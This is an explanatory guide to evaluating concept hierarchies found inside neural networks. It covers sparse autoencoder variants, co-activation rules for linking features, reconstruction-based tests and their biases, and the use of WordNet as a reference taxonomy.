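# How to Evaluate the Unsupervised Discovery of Concept Hierarchies in Neural Networks

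## What a discovered concept hierarchy is, and what there is to judge

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, such as animal, bird, and rooster. Unsupervised discovery of concept hierarchies tries to find such an arrangement inside a trained neural network, using the numbers the network computes and no labels that name the concepts in advance. It is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what goes on inside networks. The result is usually a graph whose nodes are candidate concepts and whose links run from more general concepts to more specific ones. People want these graphs to help them navigate tens of thousands of candidate concepts and to steer a model by changing a whole family of concepts at once, so wrong links cause problems. Because discovery uses no labels, it provides no correct hierarchy to compare the graph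 against, and someone has to check separately whether the graph is right.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A network processes an input in layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers called the activation. One version of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, turns a photograph into 768 numbers. A single position in such a vector rarely represents one concept. Most current methods assume that concepts correspond to directions in the vector space. They also assume that there are many more of these directions than dimensions, and that only a few are active on any one input. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) writes this "linear representation hypothesis" as x = Dz, where x is the activation, the columns of D are nearly orthogonal concept directions, and z is a long vector of mostly zeros.

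A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for finding those directions. Its encoder turns x into z, and its decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = TopK(E(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices and b is a bias vector. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E, D and b to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² small over a large collection of activations. Without the limit on active entries, z could carry the same information in endless ways that mean nothing to a person. An older method gets sparsity by penalizing the total strength of z's entries, but *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) points out that this systematically shrinks those strengths.

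A feature is one position in z together with the matching column of D, so it has a strength on every input and a direction in activation space. It has no name until researchers give it one, often by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), CLIP reduces a photograph to a vector of 768 numbers, and the SAE expands these into 6,144 strengths, of which 64, about 1%, are above zero. Adding up the 64 corresponding directions, each multiplied by its strength, gives back something close to the original vector. If the photograph shows a rooster in a farmyard and training went well, one of the 64 fires on birds in general, one on chickens, one on roosters, and others on grass or fencing. Grandien and colleagues found a chain like this in one of their SAEs, with chickens under a bird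 concept, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The SAE also grouped angels with the birds, probably because both have wings.

### Why the result is a graph and usually not a tree

Grandien and colleagues define a link as running from a parent, which stands for a more general property of the input, to a child, which stands for a more specific one within the parent's scope. The child's presence should typically imply the parent's, as a rooster in a picture implies a bird. This definition covers more than "is a kind of" relations. For example, they place tennis racket under tennis. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026), whose method works on small patches of an image, accepts both "leatherback turtle" (a kind) and "turtle shell" (a part) as children of "turtle". An evaluator whose reference hierarchy contains only kinds will mark "turtle shell" as an error.

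The graph is directed because its links run from more general concepts to more specific ones. It is acyclic because no concept is more general than itself. Such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A tree also limits each concept to one parent, but many concepts have more than one. A rooster, for example, is both a bird and a farm animal. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that forcing such a concept under one parent drops a real dependency, and that these omissions accumulate across a hierarchy. If the reference hierarchy used for evaluation gives rooster two parents, a tree-building method can find at most one of the two links, however good its features are.

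Dropping the restriction so that a method may add extra parents can also produce false ones. Shen and colleagues list several causes, including features that merely occur together, near-duplicates of the child, and grandparents mistaken for parents. Some concepts have no sensible parent, so not every feature needs a place in the graph, and a method that always assigns a parent will invent one for them.

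### How the methods arrive at a hierarchy

Some methods build the links into training. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduce the H-SAE, which attaches a small SAE to every feature of a larger one. The top-level features stand for broad concepts such as dog. Each small SAE works in its own low-dimensional subspace, runs only when its parent is active, and keeps a single child, such as corgi. The reconstruction adds a correction for corgi-given-dog to the dog direction. The result is a two-level hierarchy whose links are fixed before training, so training determines only what the nodes mean. In the version that Grandien and colleagues examined, 361 parents had exactly 16 children each, regardless of how many kinds of each concept exist.

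The Tree SAE (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, *Tree SAE*, 2026) also learns which parent each feature has. Its features sit in layers, and a list records one parent in an earlier layer for each feature (or an imaginary root, for features without a parent), so the output is an explicit tree. A gate sets a child's strength to zero wherever its parent is inactive, and the loss requires each layer, together with all earlier layers, to reconstruct the activation. Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have high reconstruction error. Because of the gate, a child can never fire without its parent, so their firing together is no evidence that their concepts are related. The same is true of the H-SAE.

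In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four SAEs side by side, with 2,048 features in the coarsest and 16,384 in the finest. Every 5,000 training steps, the method matches each feature to the most similar feature in the next coarser SAE, which becomes its parent. The 20% of features with the weakest matches stay unattached. Between these updates, an extra loss term pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's contributions, and training also randomly replaces parents with their children, so that a parent and its children become roughly interchangeable. The output is a forest of many separate trees. Luo and colleagues call their method HSAE, which is different from H-SAE.

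The AG-SAE of Shen and colleagues, the newest of the explicit methods, lets a feature have zero, one or several parents. It alternates between drawing a graph over the current features and using that graph to guide their retraining. When it draws the graph, it compares whole sets of parents, including the empty set, and accepts a set only if the child improves the reconstruction beyond what those parents supply.

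Another group of methods favours general features during training but does not output links between features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use nested dictionaries of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and sum one reconstruction loss for each size. The first m₁ features must therefore reconstruct the activation alone, as must the first m₂, and so on. If the first block holds 96 features, those 96 must reconstruct the activation for every picture, so training favours widely useful features in that block, while later blocks can hold more specialised ones. The output is an ordered list of features in blocks.

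Zaigrajew and colleagues also call their method a Matryoshka SAE, but they nest sparsity levels. They apply TopK to the same input several times with increasing k, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors. Each larger selection contains the smaller ones, so the few strongest features have to capture the coarse content. There are no fixed blocks, so a feature's generality shows only in the values of k at which it is selected.

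Costa and colleagues' MP-SAE adapts matching pursuit, an old signal-processing algorithm. The encoder picks the single feature that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, picks the best fit to the remainder, and repeats. After each subtraction, the remainder is orthogonal to the feature just picked. They chose this design because earlier work on language models suggests that parent and child directions tend to be orthogonal, while siblings can overlap. An MP-SAE produces a sequence of features for each input but, again, no links between features.

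A method can also link features after training. Wittenmayer and colleagues train a Matryoshka SAE on image patches, then connect features according to how regularly one is active when the other is, which gives a DAG. In one published fragment of the graph, "motor car" is surrounded by its more specific concepts. Grandien and colleagues note that most hierarchical SAE methods don't output a graph. Comparing these methods therefore requires adding a step like this, and the evaluation then measures that step as well as the method.

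Hierarchical clustering doesn't use SAEs. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) collected the activation vectors that BERT, an early language model from Google, produces for words in context, and grouped them from the bottom up. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two closest clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) follows the same procedure and specifies the merging rule, Ward's criterion, which picks the merge that adds least to the variance within clusters. The record of merges is a binary hierarchy with unnamed inner nodes. Researchers often cut it into a flat set of groups and discard the hierarchy. Dalvi and colleagues used 1,000 groups, and the clustering baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used 400. An evaluator needs the full merge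 record, because a flat set of clusters has no links to score.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

*Does the network encode the hierarchy?* Researchers can study this without a discovery method by starting from a known hierarchy and looking for its trace in the activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) does this for relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. Earlier work had found hierarchical geometry in a language model's output vocabulary, but it covered only that one static layer and concepts that fit in a single token (a word or piece of a word). The 2026 study also examines longer names and other layers.

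Developers of discovery methods want to know whether a method recovered what the network encodes. This question is the hardest to answer directly, because nobody has an independent list of what a real network encodes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using synthetic data with a hierarchy they built in, but such data is less realistic.

*Does the discovered hierarchy match a human taxonomy?* This question is easier to measure than the other two, so researchers often use it as a proxy for them. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, uses SAEs to examine whether vision models' representations match the taxonomy behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

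If a discovered graph agrees with an independent taxonomy far beyond chance, that is decent evidence on all three questions, because the agreement would be hard to explain unless the network encodes something like the taxonomy and the method picks it up. A poor match settles only the question about the taxonomy. Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" concept in an SAE trained on CLIP, with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under it. No sensible taxonomy of objects has that branch, but CLIP learned from captions, and they attribute the grouping to the shared word. If they are right, the method worked and the graph shows something true about CLIP. The link would then be useful to someone auditing CLIP, though not to someone hoping to extract a taxonomy of the world.

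### Four places a wrong link can come from

Consider an invented case. A method returns the link fish → dolphin, the reference files dolphins under mammals, and the score goes down.

The error may be in the network. Dolphins look like fish and appear in similar scenes with similar captions, so the network may represent them as a kind of fish. As with the pools, the link would then accurately describe the network's incorrect representation.

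An error in the hierarchy may come from the feature extractor. SAEs sometimes merge concepts that often occur together into one feature, because they are trained to keep few features active; Bussmann and colleagues give "red triangle" as an example. A feature labelled "fish" could point halfway between fish and open water, and fire on dolphins because of the water. Extractors also cause missing links, most often through absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on inputs that a more specific feature covers.

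The rule that links features could produce a wrong link even if both features are clean. Photographs of dolphins in aquariums tend to include fish, so a rule based on whole-image activations can link the dolphin and fish features. Wittenmayer and colleagues give field and cow as another pair that can be linked this way, which is one reason they work with image patches. Cao and colleagues document a case in a language model, where a feature for time words ("today", "morning") acquired a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat" because the time feature was active on those words, though only weakly.

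The reference may also be wrong, or at least wrong for this link. "Dolphin" is also a name for the mahi-mahi, which is a fish. If the images behind the dolphin feature show mahi-mahi, the link is correct and the evaluator has looked up the wrong sense of the word.

All four causes produce the same link in the output and count equally against the method, so telling them apart takes a separate check for each. To check the network, one can train a probe (a simple classifier) to detect fish from labelled activations, and see whether it fires on dolphins with no fish in view. Checking the extractor means looking at everything the "fish" feature responds to, even weakly. One can check the link rule by redrawing the graph from patches or with a stricter threshold, and the reference by looking at the dolphin images. Few evaluations do all of this for every link, and checking a sample of the disagreements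 is usually all that is practical. Grandien and colleagues saw similar weaknesses on three very different encoders and concluded that SAE training, not the underlying networks, is mostly responsible. That seems plausible, but they built nearly all of their graphs from co-activation, so the link rule may also contribute.

### The order of work

1. Decide which of the three questions the evaluation has to answer, and for whom.
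2. Fix the network, the layer and the data. Keep separate data for training the features, drawing the graph and scoring it, as Grandien and colleagues do.
3. Obtain the graph. If the method outputs none, choose a link rule and its thresholds before looking at any reference.
4. Check the features before the links. A link between two features that mean nothing can't be right, whatever its score.
5. Choose a reference hierarchy made independently of the method, match features to its concepts, and measure agreement against what chance would give.
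6. Go through the disagreements, or a random sample of them, and sort out which come from gaps or ambiguities in the reference.
7. Add tests that need no full reference: single relations known in advance, synthetic data with a built-in hierarchy, and reference-free measures computed from the graph and the activations.
8. State the result as an answer to the question from step 1, together with the link rule and the reference that produced it.

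## Turning features into a graph that can be scored

Most methods output features without links, so the evaluator usually has to supply a rule for linking them, and the score then depends on that rule too. Grandien and colleagues compared six SAE types, of which only the H-SAE came with its own graph. The other five got their links from one rule based on which features fire together.

Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of using co-activation this way in *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*. They trained SAEs on text embeddings, which each summarise a whole document in a single vector, and suggested that the features form "feature families", clusters of related concepts with a hierarchy inside them. In a table of how often each pair of features fires together, the families appear as blocks along the diagonal, with little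 co-activation outside them. According to Grandien and colleagues, Ye and colleagues measured how hierarchical a family is by comparing how often parents fire with their children and how often the children fire with each other. For example, the owl and rooster features should both fire with the bird feature, but rarely with each other.

### Activation coverage

Activation coverage measures how consistently a parent is active when its child is. For a candidate parent p and a candidate child c,

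coverage(p | c) = (number of inputs on which p and c are both active) / (number of inputs on which c is active)

The rule draws a link p → c when coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a rooster feature fires on 200 images, and a bird feature fires on 180 of those. Bird's coverage of rooster is 180/200 = 0.90. The bird feature fires on 3,000 images in total, so rooster's coverage of bird is 180/3,000 = 0.06. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, the graph includes the edge bird → rooster but not the reverse.

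The two fractions have the same numerator, so the direction depends only on how often each feature fires. If only one link passes the threshold, the more frequent feature becomes the parent. Skewed data can reverse the link. In a collection of farm photographs where almost every bird is a chicken, a bird feature that misses some chickens can fire less often than the chicken feature and become its child. For two near-duplicate features, both links can pass the threshold, creating a cycle. The evaluator then has to break the cycle or merge the features.

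Wittenmayer and colleagues used a language model to judge the directions of their links. For each of 1,000 sampled links, they showed it the five images that most strongly activated each linked feature, with the active regions highlighted. The judge rated both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and identified a clear parent-child direction in 376 of these. Its direction matched the graph's in 300 of the 376, or 80%. This figure excludes the 351 pairs with coherent concepts but no clear parent-child relation. If those count as failures, the judge confirmed 41% of the links between coherent concepts. That is probably too low, because five images may not be enough to show a relation that exists. But the 80% measures accuracy on direction alone, so it is weak evidence of how many links are real.

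Their own link rule uses a weighted form of coverage, computed over image patches:

C(p | c) = (sum of c's strengths on patches where p and c are both active) / (sum of c's strengths on all patches where c is active)

The weights make a child's strong activations count for more. Suppose the rooster feature fires with strength 2 on the 180 inputs it shares with bird, and with strength 0.5 on the other 20, which may not clearly show roosters. Weighted coverage is then 360/370 = 0.97, higher than the unweighted 0.90. Now suppose the 20 are the clearest roosters, with strength 5 against 1 for the rest, and absorption has switched the bird feature off on them. Weighted coverage drops to 180/280 = 0.64, so the correct link between rooster and bird falls below the threshold of 0.75 that Wittenmayer and colleagues use.

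The weights depend only on the child's strength, so a parent that is barely active counts as much as one that fires strongly. This makes the definition of "active" important. Cao and colleagues' formula counts any strength above zero as active, while Wittenmayer and colleagues require a minimum strength, which they estimate to reproduce the sparsity of training. An evaluation should state this cutoff along with the coverage threshold.

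### Masked cosine similarity

Masked cosine similarity (MCS) compares how strongly two features fire. It comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023). According to *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, that paper used it to find similar features by how much they fire on the same data. The original version computes the cosine similarity between the two features' strengths over the tokens where the first is active, then over the tokens where the second is active, and keeps the larger value. The order of the features doesn't affect the result, so this version can't give the edge between them a direction.

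To draw trees of features, Bussmann and colleagues kept only the half that looks at the child's tokens:

MCS(p → c) = Σ p(x)c(x) / (√Σ p(x)² · √Σ c(x)²), summing over inputs x where c is active

If every active strength is set to 1, this formula becomes binary MCS, which is the square root of activation coverage. The rooster example scores √0.90 ≈ 0.95. Binary MCS therefore ranks pairs exactly as coverage does, but a threshold of 0.6 on binary MCS is equivalent to a threshold of 0.36 on coverage.

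With real strengths, the cosine rises when parent and child grow stronger together. It doesn't change if every strength of the parent shrinks by the same factor, so a parent that is faintly active throughout can still score close to 1. Bussmann and colleagues tried to weaken links involving faint features by multiplying the cosine by the child's maximum strength divided by the parent's. They then required a score of at least 0.6, which no pair can reach if the child's maximum is less than 60% of the parent's. Yet Grandien and colleagues expect a parent in a good hierarchy to fire at least as strongly as its child, so the factor penalises pairs that fit this expectation.

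Cao and colleagues compared four versions of MCS on their Tree SAEs, with or without the scaling and with real-valued or binary strengths. Unscaled binary MCS, which is plain coverage up to a square root, gave the best links by their own test, and scaled MCS with real-valued strengths gave the worst.

Bussmann and colleagues built their trees to display groups of features that might show absorption, not as a general evaluation. They started from a feature in a small SAE, found its children in a wider SAE, and repeated the search in a still wider one. When a child had several qualifying parents, they kept only the highest-scoring one to make the picture readable. An evaluator who borrows the procedure should score the links before that last step, because it deletes correct second parents.

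### Features that cover everything

Some features are active on most inputs. Suppose one fires on a random 95% of images. It will fire on about 95% of rooster images, so its coverage of rooster is about 0.95, higher than bird's. Its coverage of every other child is about the same, so even with a strict threshold of 0.9, it would become a parent of almost every other feature.

The problem shows up when we divide coverage by the parent's base rate, which is the share of all inputs on which the parent fires. This ratio is 1 when parent and child fire independently. The table is for a hypothetical collection of 100,000 images and adds an animal feature that fires on a fifth of them.

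| Candidate parent of rooster | Base rate | Coverage | Coverage ÷ base rate | (Coverage − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.03 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.90 |
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.96 | 4.8 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated dense feature | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The ratio is useful for flagging suspect parents, but it ranks them poorly. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the parent's base rate, so a very general parent gets a low value even when it covers its child perfectly. This is why animal scores 4.8 and bird scores 30, though both are correct. The last column avoids this problem by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the parent achieves. The ratio is also the same if parent and child are swapped, so coverage is still needed to tell which is the parent.

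Comparing coverage with the base rate catches only those dense features that fire independently of the child. A dense feature can also respond to something many inputs share, such as being in the middle of a sentence, and its coverage can then exceed its base rate even though it is unrelated in meaning to the child.

### From pairwise scores to a graph

With 6,144 features there are about 37.7 million ordered pairs, and a threshold alone leaves a tangle. Grandien and colleagues turn it into a graph in six steps:

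1. Compute every feature's strength on 500,000 images set aside for this purpose. Keep the 64 strongest features for each image, and count a feature as active if its remaining strength is above zero.
2. Discard features that are active on fewer than 20 of the images.
3. Apply the rule of Wittenmayer and colleagues with a threshold of 0.9, which gives a first graph.
4. Keep each root (a node without parents) that has at least five descendants, along with those descendants, and remove all other nodes.
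5. Remove every node whose children amount to 5% or more of all features, which here means about 307 children.
6. Remove each link that a longer path makes redundant. If the graph contains bird → chicken → rooster, the direct link bird → rooster goes. This step is called transitive reduction.

The minimum of 20 firings leaves a lot of noise. Under plain coverage, a child with exactly 20 firings gets a link if the parent is active on at least 18 of them. A parent whose true coverage is 0.8, below the 0.9 threshold, passes about 21% of the time by luck, while one whose true coverage is exactly 0.9 fails about 32% of the time. With 200 firings, the 0.8 parent almost never passes. Because the procedure keeps pairs with high coverage on this sample, their coverage will tend to be higher there than on new data, which is a reason to score on separate images, as Grandien and colleagues do.

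The threshold of 0.9 is a compromise between consistent links and a reasonably large graph. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose 0.75 by inspecting the resulting hierarchies and taking the lowest value that avoided spurious children. They found that this value also worked well for other SAEs and datasets. But when someone chooses a threshold by eye, their judgement of which links are good shapes the graph, so human ratings of those links partly measure how well the threshold was tuned.

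Their user study has a related weakness. Participants saw 990 linked pairs and 110 random pairs, and rated most of the linked pairs "mostly" or "fully" related. But the researchers excluded anyone who gave a random pair more than 3 out of 5, which removes careless participants but also widens the gap between linked and random pairs. The ratings also measure relatedness, which doesn't establish that one concept is the parent of the other, since two sibling concepts can be closely related.

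Removing small components can lower recall, the share of the reference's links that the graph recovers. A dog feature with four breeds under it and no parent has only four descendants, so it disappears from the graph, however accurate its links are. The limit on children can likewise remove a genuine top-level concept. Both steps suit someone who wants a clean graph to browse, but for a comparison with a reference hierarchy, it is safer to report results with and without them.

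Coverage isn't transitive, so a path in the transitively reduced graph can link two features even when the first doesn't cover the second. Suppose a chicken feature fires on 2,000 images, including all 200 roosters, and the bird feature fires on only the other 1,800 because of absorption. Bird then covers 90% of chicken, and chicken covers all of rooster, but bird covers none of rooster. The graph still contains the path bird → chicken → rooster, which recovers a true ancestor that the pairwise rule missed. In other graphs the same gap could produce a false ancestor, so an evaluator who scores all ancestor-descendant pairs should know that some of them may never have passed the coverage threshold.

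### How much the choices change the result

Grandien and colleagues varied the threshold, the clean-up steps and the similarity measure, using SAEs trained on CLIP. They left out the H-SAE, whose graph doesn't depend on any of these choices.

Changing the threshold mainly affected the size of the graph, the measured coverage, and the correlation between parents' and children's strengths. Very high thresholds shrank the graphs noticeably. The SAE types stayed in largely the same order.

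Keeping the nodes with too many children mostly affected the standard TopK SAE. Its graph grew, its features became less coherent on average, and its active parents less often had an active child. Keeping the small components had similar effects on the TopK SAE and on the EWG-SAE, an SAE that divides its features into groups with different sparsity penalties. Transitive reduction had almost no effect on the scores.

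Replacing coverage with MCS also preserved the main trends, but the resulting links had much lower coverage and less consistent strengths. The drop in coverage is expected because the original links were selected for high coverage. For the same reason, high coverage in the original graphs is weak evidence about the SAEs that produced them.

These results support using the pipeline to rank SAE types on CLIP. They give less support to the absolute scores, which change with the choices. All the variants depend on co-activation, so the results don't show what a rule based on something else, such as the features' directions, would have found.

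A link rule can leave the graph empty even when the SAE reconstructs its inputs well. The matching pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) had the best reconstruction of the six types on CLIP, leaving 6% of the variance unexplained against 11% for the TopK SAE, yet its graph was empty, and even very low thresholds gave at most a tiny one. Grandien and colleagues think the step-by-step encoder is the likely cause, because once it has subtracted one feature's contribution, others with similar directions have little left to explain. Such features rarely fire together, so they can't pass a coverage threshold.

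That explanation applies best to features with similar directions. The MP-SAE's designers expected parents and children to have nearly orthogonal directions, and subtracting an orthogonal parent should leave the child's contribution intact. So the empty graph may also mean that the MP-SAE didn't learn nearly orthogonal parent-child pairs on CLIP.

MCS did produce a graph for the MP-SAE, with about 504 nodes, but parents were active on only 12% of their children's inputs. By Grandien and colleagues' proxy for specificity, the child was more specific than the parent in only 3% of links, compared with about 50% for random links, so nearly all the links pointed the wrong way. Loosening a rule until links appear doesn't help if the links are this poor. An empty graph should be reported in a results table as "no graph under this rule", because a score of zero would wrongly suggest that the method's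 links had been checked and all found false.

### Why high coverage is not enough

Cao and colleagues looked for pairs of features with high coverage but unrelated meanings, and found them in several kinds of SAE. They used GPT-2 small and SAEs with 24,576 features.

Feature 3098 in one of their Tree SAEs fires on 20% of tokens and has no meaning they could identify. Its direction is close to the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. Yet most of the interpretable, non-dense features had perfect coverage under it. Dividing coverage by the base rate wouldn't rule 3098 out as a parent, because chance predicts coverage of only about 0.20, and 3098 fires with its supposed children five times as often as that. Some of this excess may come from the Tree SAE's gate, which switches off any child whose assigned parent is inactive. Grandien and colleagues'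 limit on the number of children would probably rule 3098 out, because it covers so many features.

Feature 1343, the time-word feature with the political child, is harder to detect because it isn't dense. It also has high coverage of two features, 7487 and 12625, that fire on more specific kinds of time expression. Its coverage of the political child, 15275, is perfect, so raising the coverage threshold can't remove that link. Requiring the parent to fire with a minimum strength might remove it, since 1343 fires only weakly on the political words, but this would also remove true links where absorption has weakened the parent's firing.

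In a Matryoshka SAE, Cao and colleagues similarly found a parent with one related and one unrelated child, both with coverage of about 0.98. Coverage is still informative, though. They sampled 100 parents in each of their TopK SAEs and ranked each parent's 20 best-covered children. Children with higher coverage generally agreed better with their parents on a second criterion.

### The reconstruction condition

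That criterion is the reconstruction condition. It requires both features to point towards what the child represents:

S(p, c) = min(d*·d_c, d*·d_p)

d_c and d_p are the directions of the child and parent features, and d* is the direction of the child's concept. All three vectors have unit length, so each product is a cosine similarity. Cao and colleagues train a probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child feature fires from all others, and take d* from the probe's weights. Taking the minimum prevents a well-aligned child from making up for an unrelated parent.

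Suppose the network represents a corgi as a general dog direction plus an equally long, orthogonal corgi correction. The concept direction d* lies halfway between the two, so the cosine of each with d* is about 0.71, and so is S. S can't be higher than this when the parent and child directions are orthogonal. If the parent were the weekday feature instead, its cosine with d* would be near zero, and so would S.

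The extra probe is needed because the child's encoder vector in the SAE can't be used to identify its parent. In a simplified analysis, Cao and colleagues show that this vector converges to roughly d_c − k·d_p, where k is the cosine between the parent's and the child's directions. Its product with d_p is k − k = 0. Training has removed the parent's direction from the encoder vector, so the product is near zero for correct and incorrect parents alike.

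The condition separates Cao and colleagues' problem cases well. Feature 3098 had a low cosine with the probe directions of all ten children they tested. The time feature aligned closely with its two time-related children and much less with the political one.

Reconstruction alone can also pick the wrong parent. For feature 7487, which represents "Monday", the time feature came third among all features in similarity to the probe direction. Second was feature 4002, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", apparently as numerical prefixes. It shares the spelling "Mon" with "Monday", and a rule based only on directions would rank it above the time feature as the parent. Cao and colleagues therefore require both coverage, to ensure that the parent is general enough to include the child, and reconstruction, to ensure that their meanings are related.

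The probe's labels come from the child feature's own firing, so d* is the direction of whatever that feature detects, which may not be a single coherent concept. If the child detects an incoherent mixture, the probe still returns a direction, and a parent can still align with it.

### A test that shares the training objective

To compare SAEs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each SAE's features. They found each parent's children with unscaled binary MCS. For the Tree SAE, they also took children directly from the tree. If the tree gave a parent seven children, for example, they took the top seven by MCS as well. They then trained a probe for each child, and a pair passed if parent and child were both among the five features whose directions best matched the probe's. Few pairs would pass by chance, because a randomly chosen parent would be in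 the top five only about 1 time in 5,000.

Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than Matryoshka, matching pursuit and TopK SAEs, whether the links came from the tree or from MCS. Links from the tree did slightly better than links from MCS. The comparison covered four sparsity levels, and the advantage over Matryoshka SAEs also held in smaller and larger dictionaries.

The difficulty is that the Tree SAE trains for both halves of this test. Its gate enforces coverage, and its loss rewards parents that point towards their children's concepts. Cao and colleagues derive the second point themselves, as an argument for the design. They consider one parent and one child, with perfect coverage and nearly orthogonal directions. Writing S_p and S_c for the two features' cosines with d*, they find that an ordinary SAE's loss is roughly

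1 − S_p² − S_c² + 2kS_pS_c

while the Tree SAE's loss, which also asks the parent's layer to reconstruct the activation alone, is roughly

2 − 2S_p² − S_c² + 2kS_pS_c

Setting k to zero and inserting three cases gives:

| Case | S_p | S_c | Ordinary loss | Tree SAE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parent, child does all the work | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child share the work | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
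| Parent takes over the child's concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same for all three arrangements, so it doesn't discourage an unrelated parent. The Tree SAE's loss penalises that case, but with a single child it is lowest for a parent that duplicates the child, not for the shared arrangement. A parent with several different children can't align fully with all of them, which presumably keeps it general in practice.

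So the test favours the Tree SAE, most clearly over the TopK SAE, whose training has no term for either condition. The comparison with the Matryoshka SAE is fairer because that method also sums reconstruction losses over nested sets of features. The main differences between the two are the gate and the tree, so the Tree SAE's advantage is decent evidence that these help to produce pairs of this kind. The Tree SAE still doesn't pass automatically, since Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some links in its trees violate the reconstruction condition.

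The cutoff of five introduces a smaller bias. If an SAE has split a concept into six near-duplicate features, they can fill the top five places and push out a correct parent, so the test also penalises redundancy. For the same reason, a fixed cutoff is stricter for larger dictionaries.

The results don't establish that the passing pairs are hierarchical in the sense a reader would expect, with a general concept above a more specific one. Showing that would require a test target that none of the SAEs was trained towards. One step would be to train the probes on independently labelled examples of each concept instead of on the child features' firing.

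## Choosing a reference hierarchy

An independent reference hierarchy lets the evaluator test methods against a target that is not part of any method's training objective. Most reference hierarchies were originally built as something else, such as a dictionary or an image collection. Their original purpose determines which concepts they contain and what their links mean, and so which discovered links count as correct.

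### WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words organised by meaning. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began it in 1985 to help people search a dictionary by concept instead of alphabetically. Its unit is the synset, which *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes as a set of synonyms that stands for one meaning. For example, {board, plank} and {board, committee} separate two meanings of "board" without defining either.

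A hypernym link connects a synset to a more general one. A link is valid if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". WordNet separately stores part-whole links, for which the test sentence is "An x is a part of y". An evaluator who wants to accept parts as children, such as turtle shell under turtle, can add those links to the reference.

WordNet's noun hierarchy had about 48,800 synsets in the early 1990s. Version 3.0 has 82,115, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. The other parts of speech are less useful as a reference. WordNet organises adjectives mainly around opposites and leaves out function words such as "the", so many of a language model's features have no place in it.

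WordNet's noun hierarchy can be finer than a network's features, although Miller and colleagues write that it seldom has more than a dozen levels. In their version, the path from canary to animal runs through finch, passerine, bird and vertebrate. A network may well have features for canaries and birds but none for finches or passerines. The discovered link bird → canary would then be correct, although WordNet does not link the two directly.

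A noun synset in WordNet usually has one parent but can have several. Around version 2.0, the average was about 1.03. Since version 2.1, all nouns have shared a single root, "entity", so having a common ancestor is no evidence that two concepts are related.

Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman", although a heroine is a kind of woman and Rosa Parks is a particular one. In *WordNet Nouns* (2006), Miller and Hristea describe how they separated the two. They went through 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and marked 7,671 as instances, including cities, rivers and planets. An instance can have several parents. Mars, for example, is both a terrestrial planet and a superior planet (one whose orbit lies outside Earth's). They disagreed about the Bible. One considered it an instance, like other sacred texts, and the other considered it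 a class, because WordNet lists several versions under it. They settled on a class. Since version 2.1, instance links have had their own symbol, so a program that reads only hypernym links will leave Berlin without a parent. An evaluator whose features include named places or people should load both kinds of link.

WordNet's makers wanted it to reflect how people store words in memory, but the evidence that it does is mixed. In experiments from the 1970s, people confirmed "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", though WordNet gives both birds the same kind of link to bird. Many psychologists took such results as evidence against a memory organised like WordNet. Miller thought the reaction times reflected how people use the words, not what the words mean. A network could show a similar effect, since it learns from usage. If its bird feature fires weakly on ostriches, a coverage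 rule may miss the link from ostrich to bird, which WordNet treats the same as the link from robin to bird.

WordNet lists words, but a language model's features fire on tokens in a text, so the evaluator also needs to know each token's sense. For SemCor, annotators assigned WordNet senses by hand in 352 articles from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses 68,228 noun tokens from SemCor, excluding names, abbreviations and multiword expressions. These tokens cover 10,409 senses, about an eighth of the noun synsets in WordNet 3.0. They yield 7,144 pairs of senses linked by hypernymy, but about 1.5 million pairs of tokens. Each pair of senses therefore appears about 200 times on average, so the number of token pairs greatly overstates the test's breadth.

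### ImageNet-1k and its WordNet ancestors

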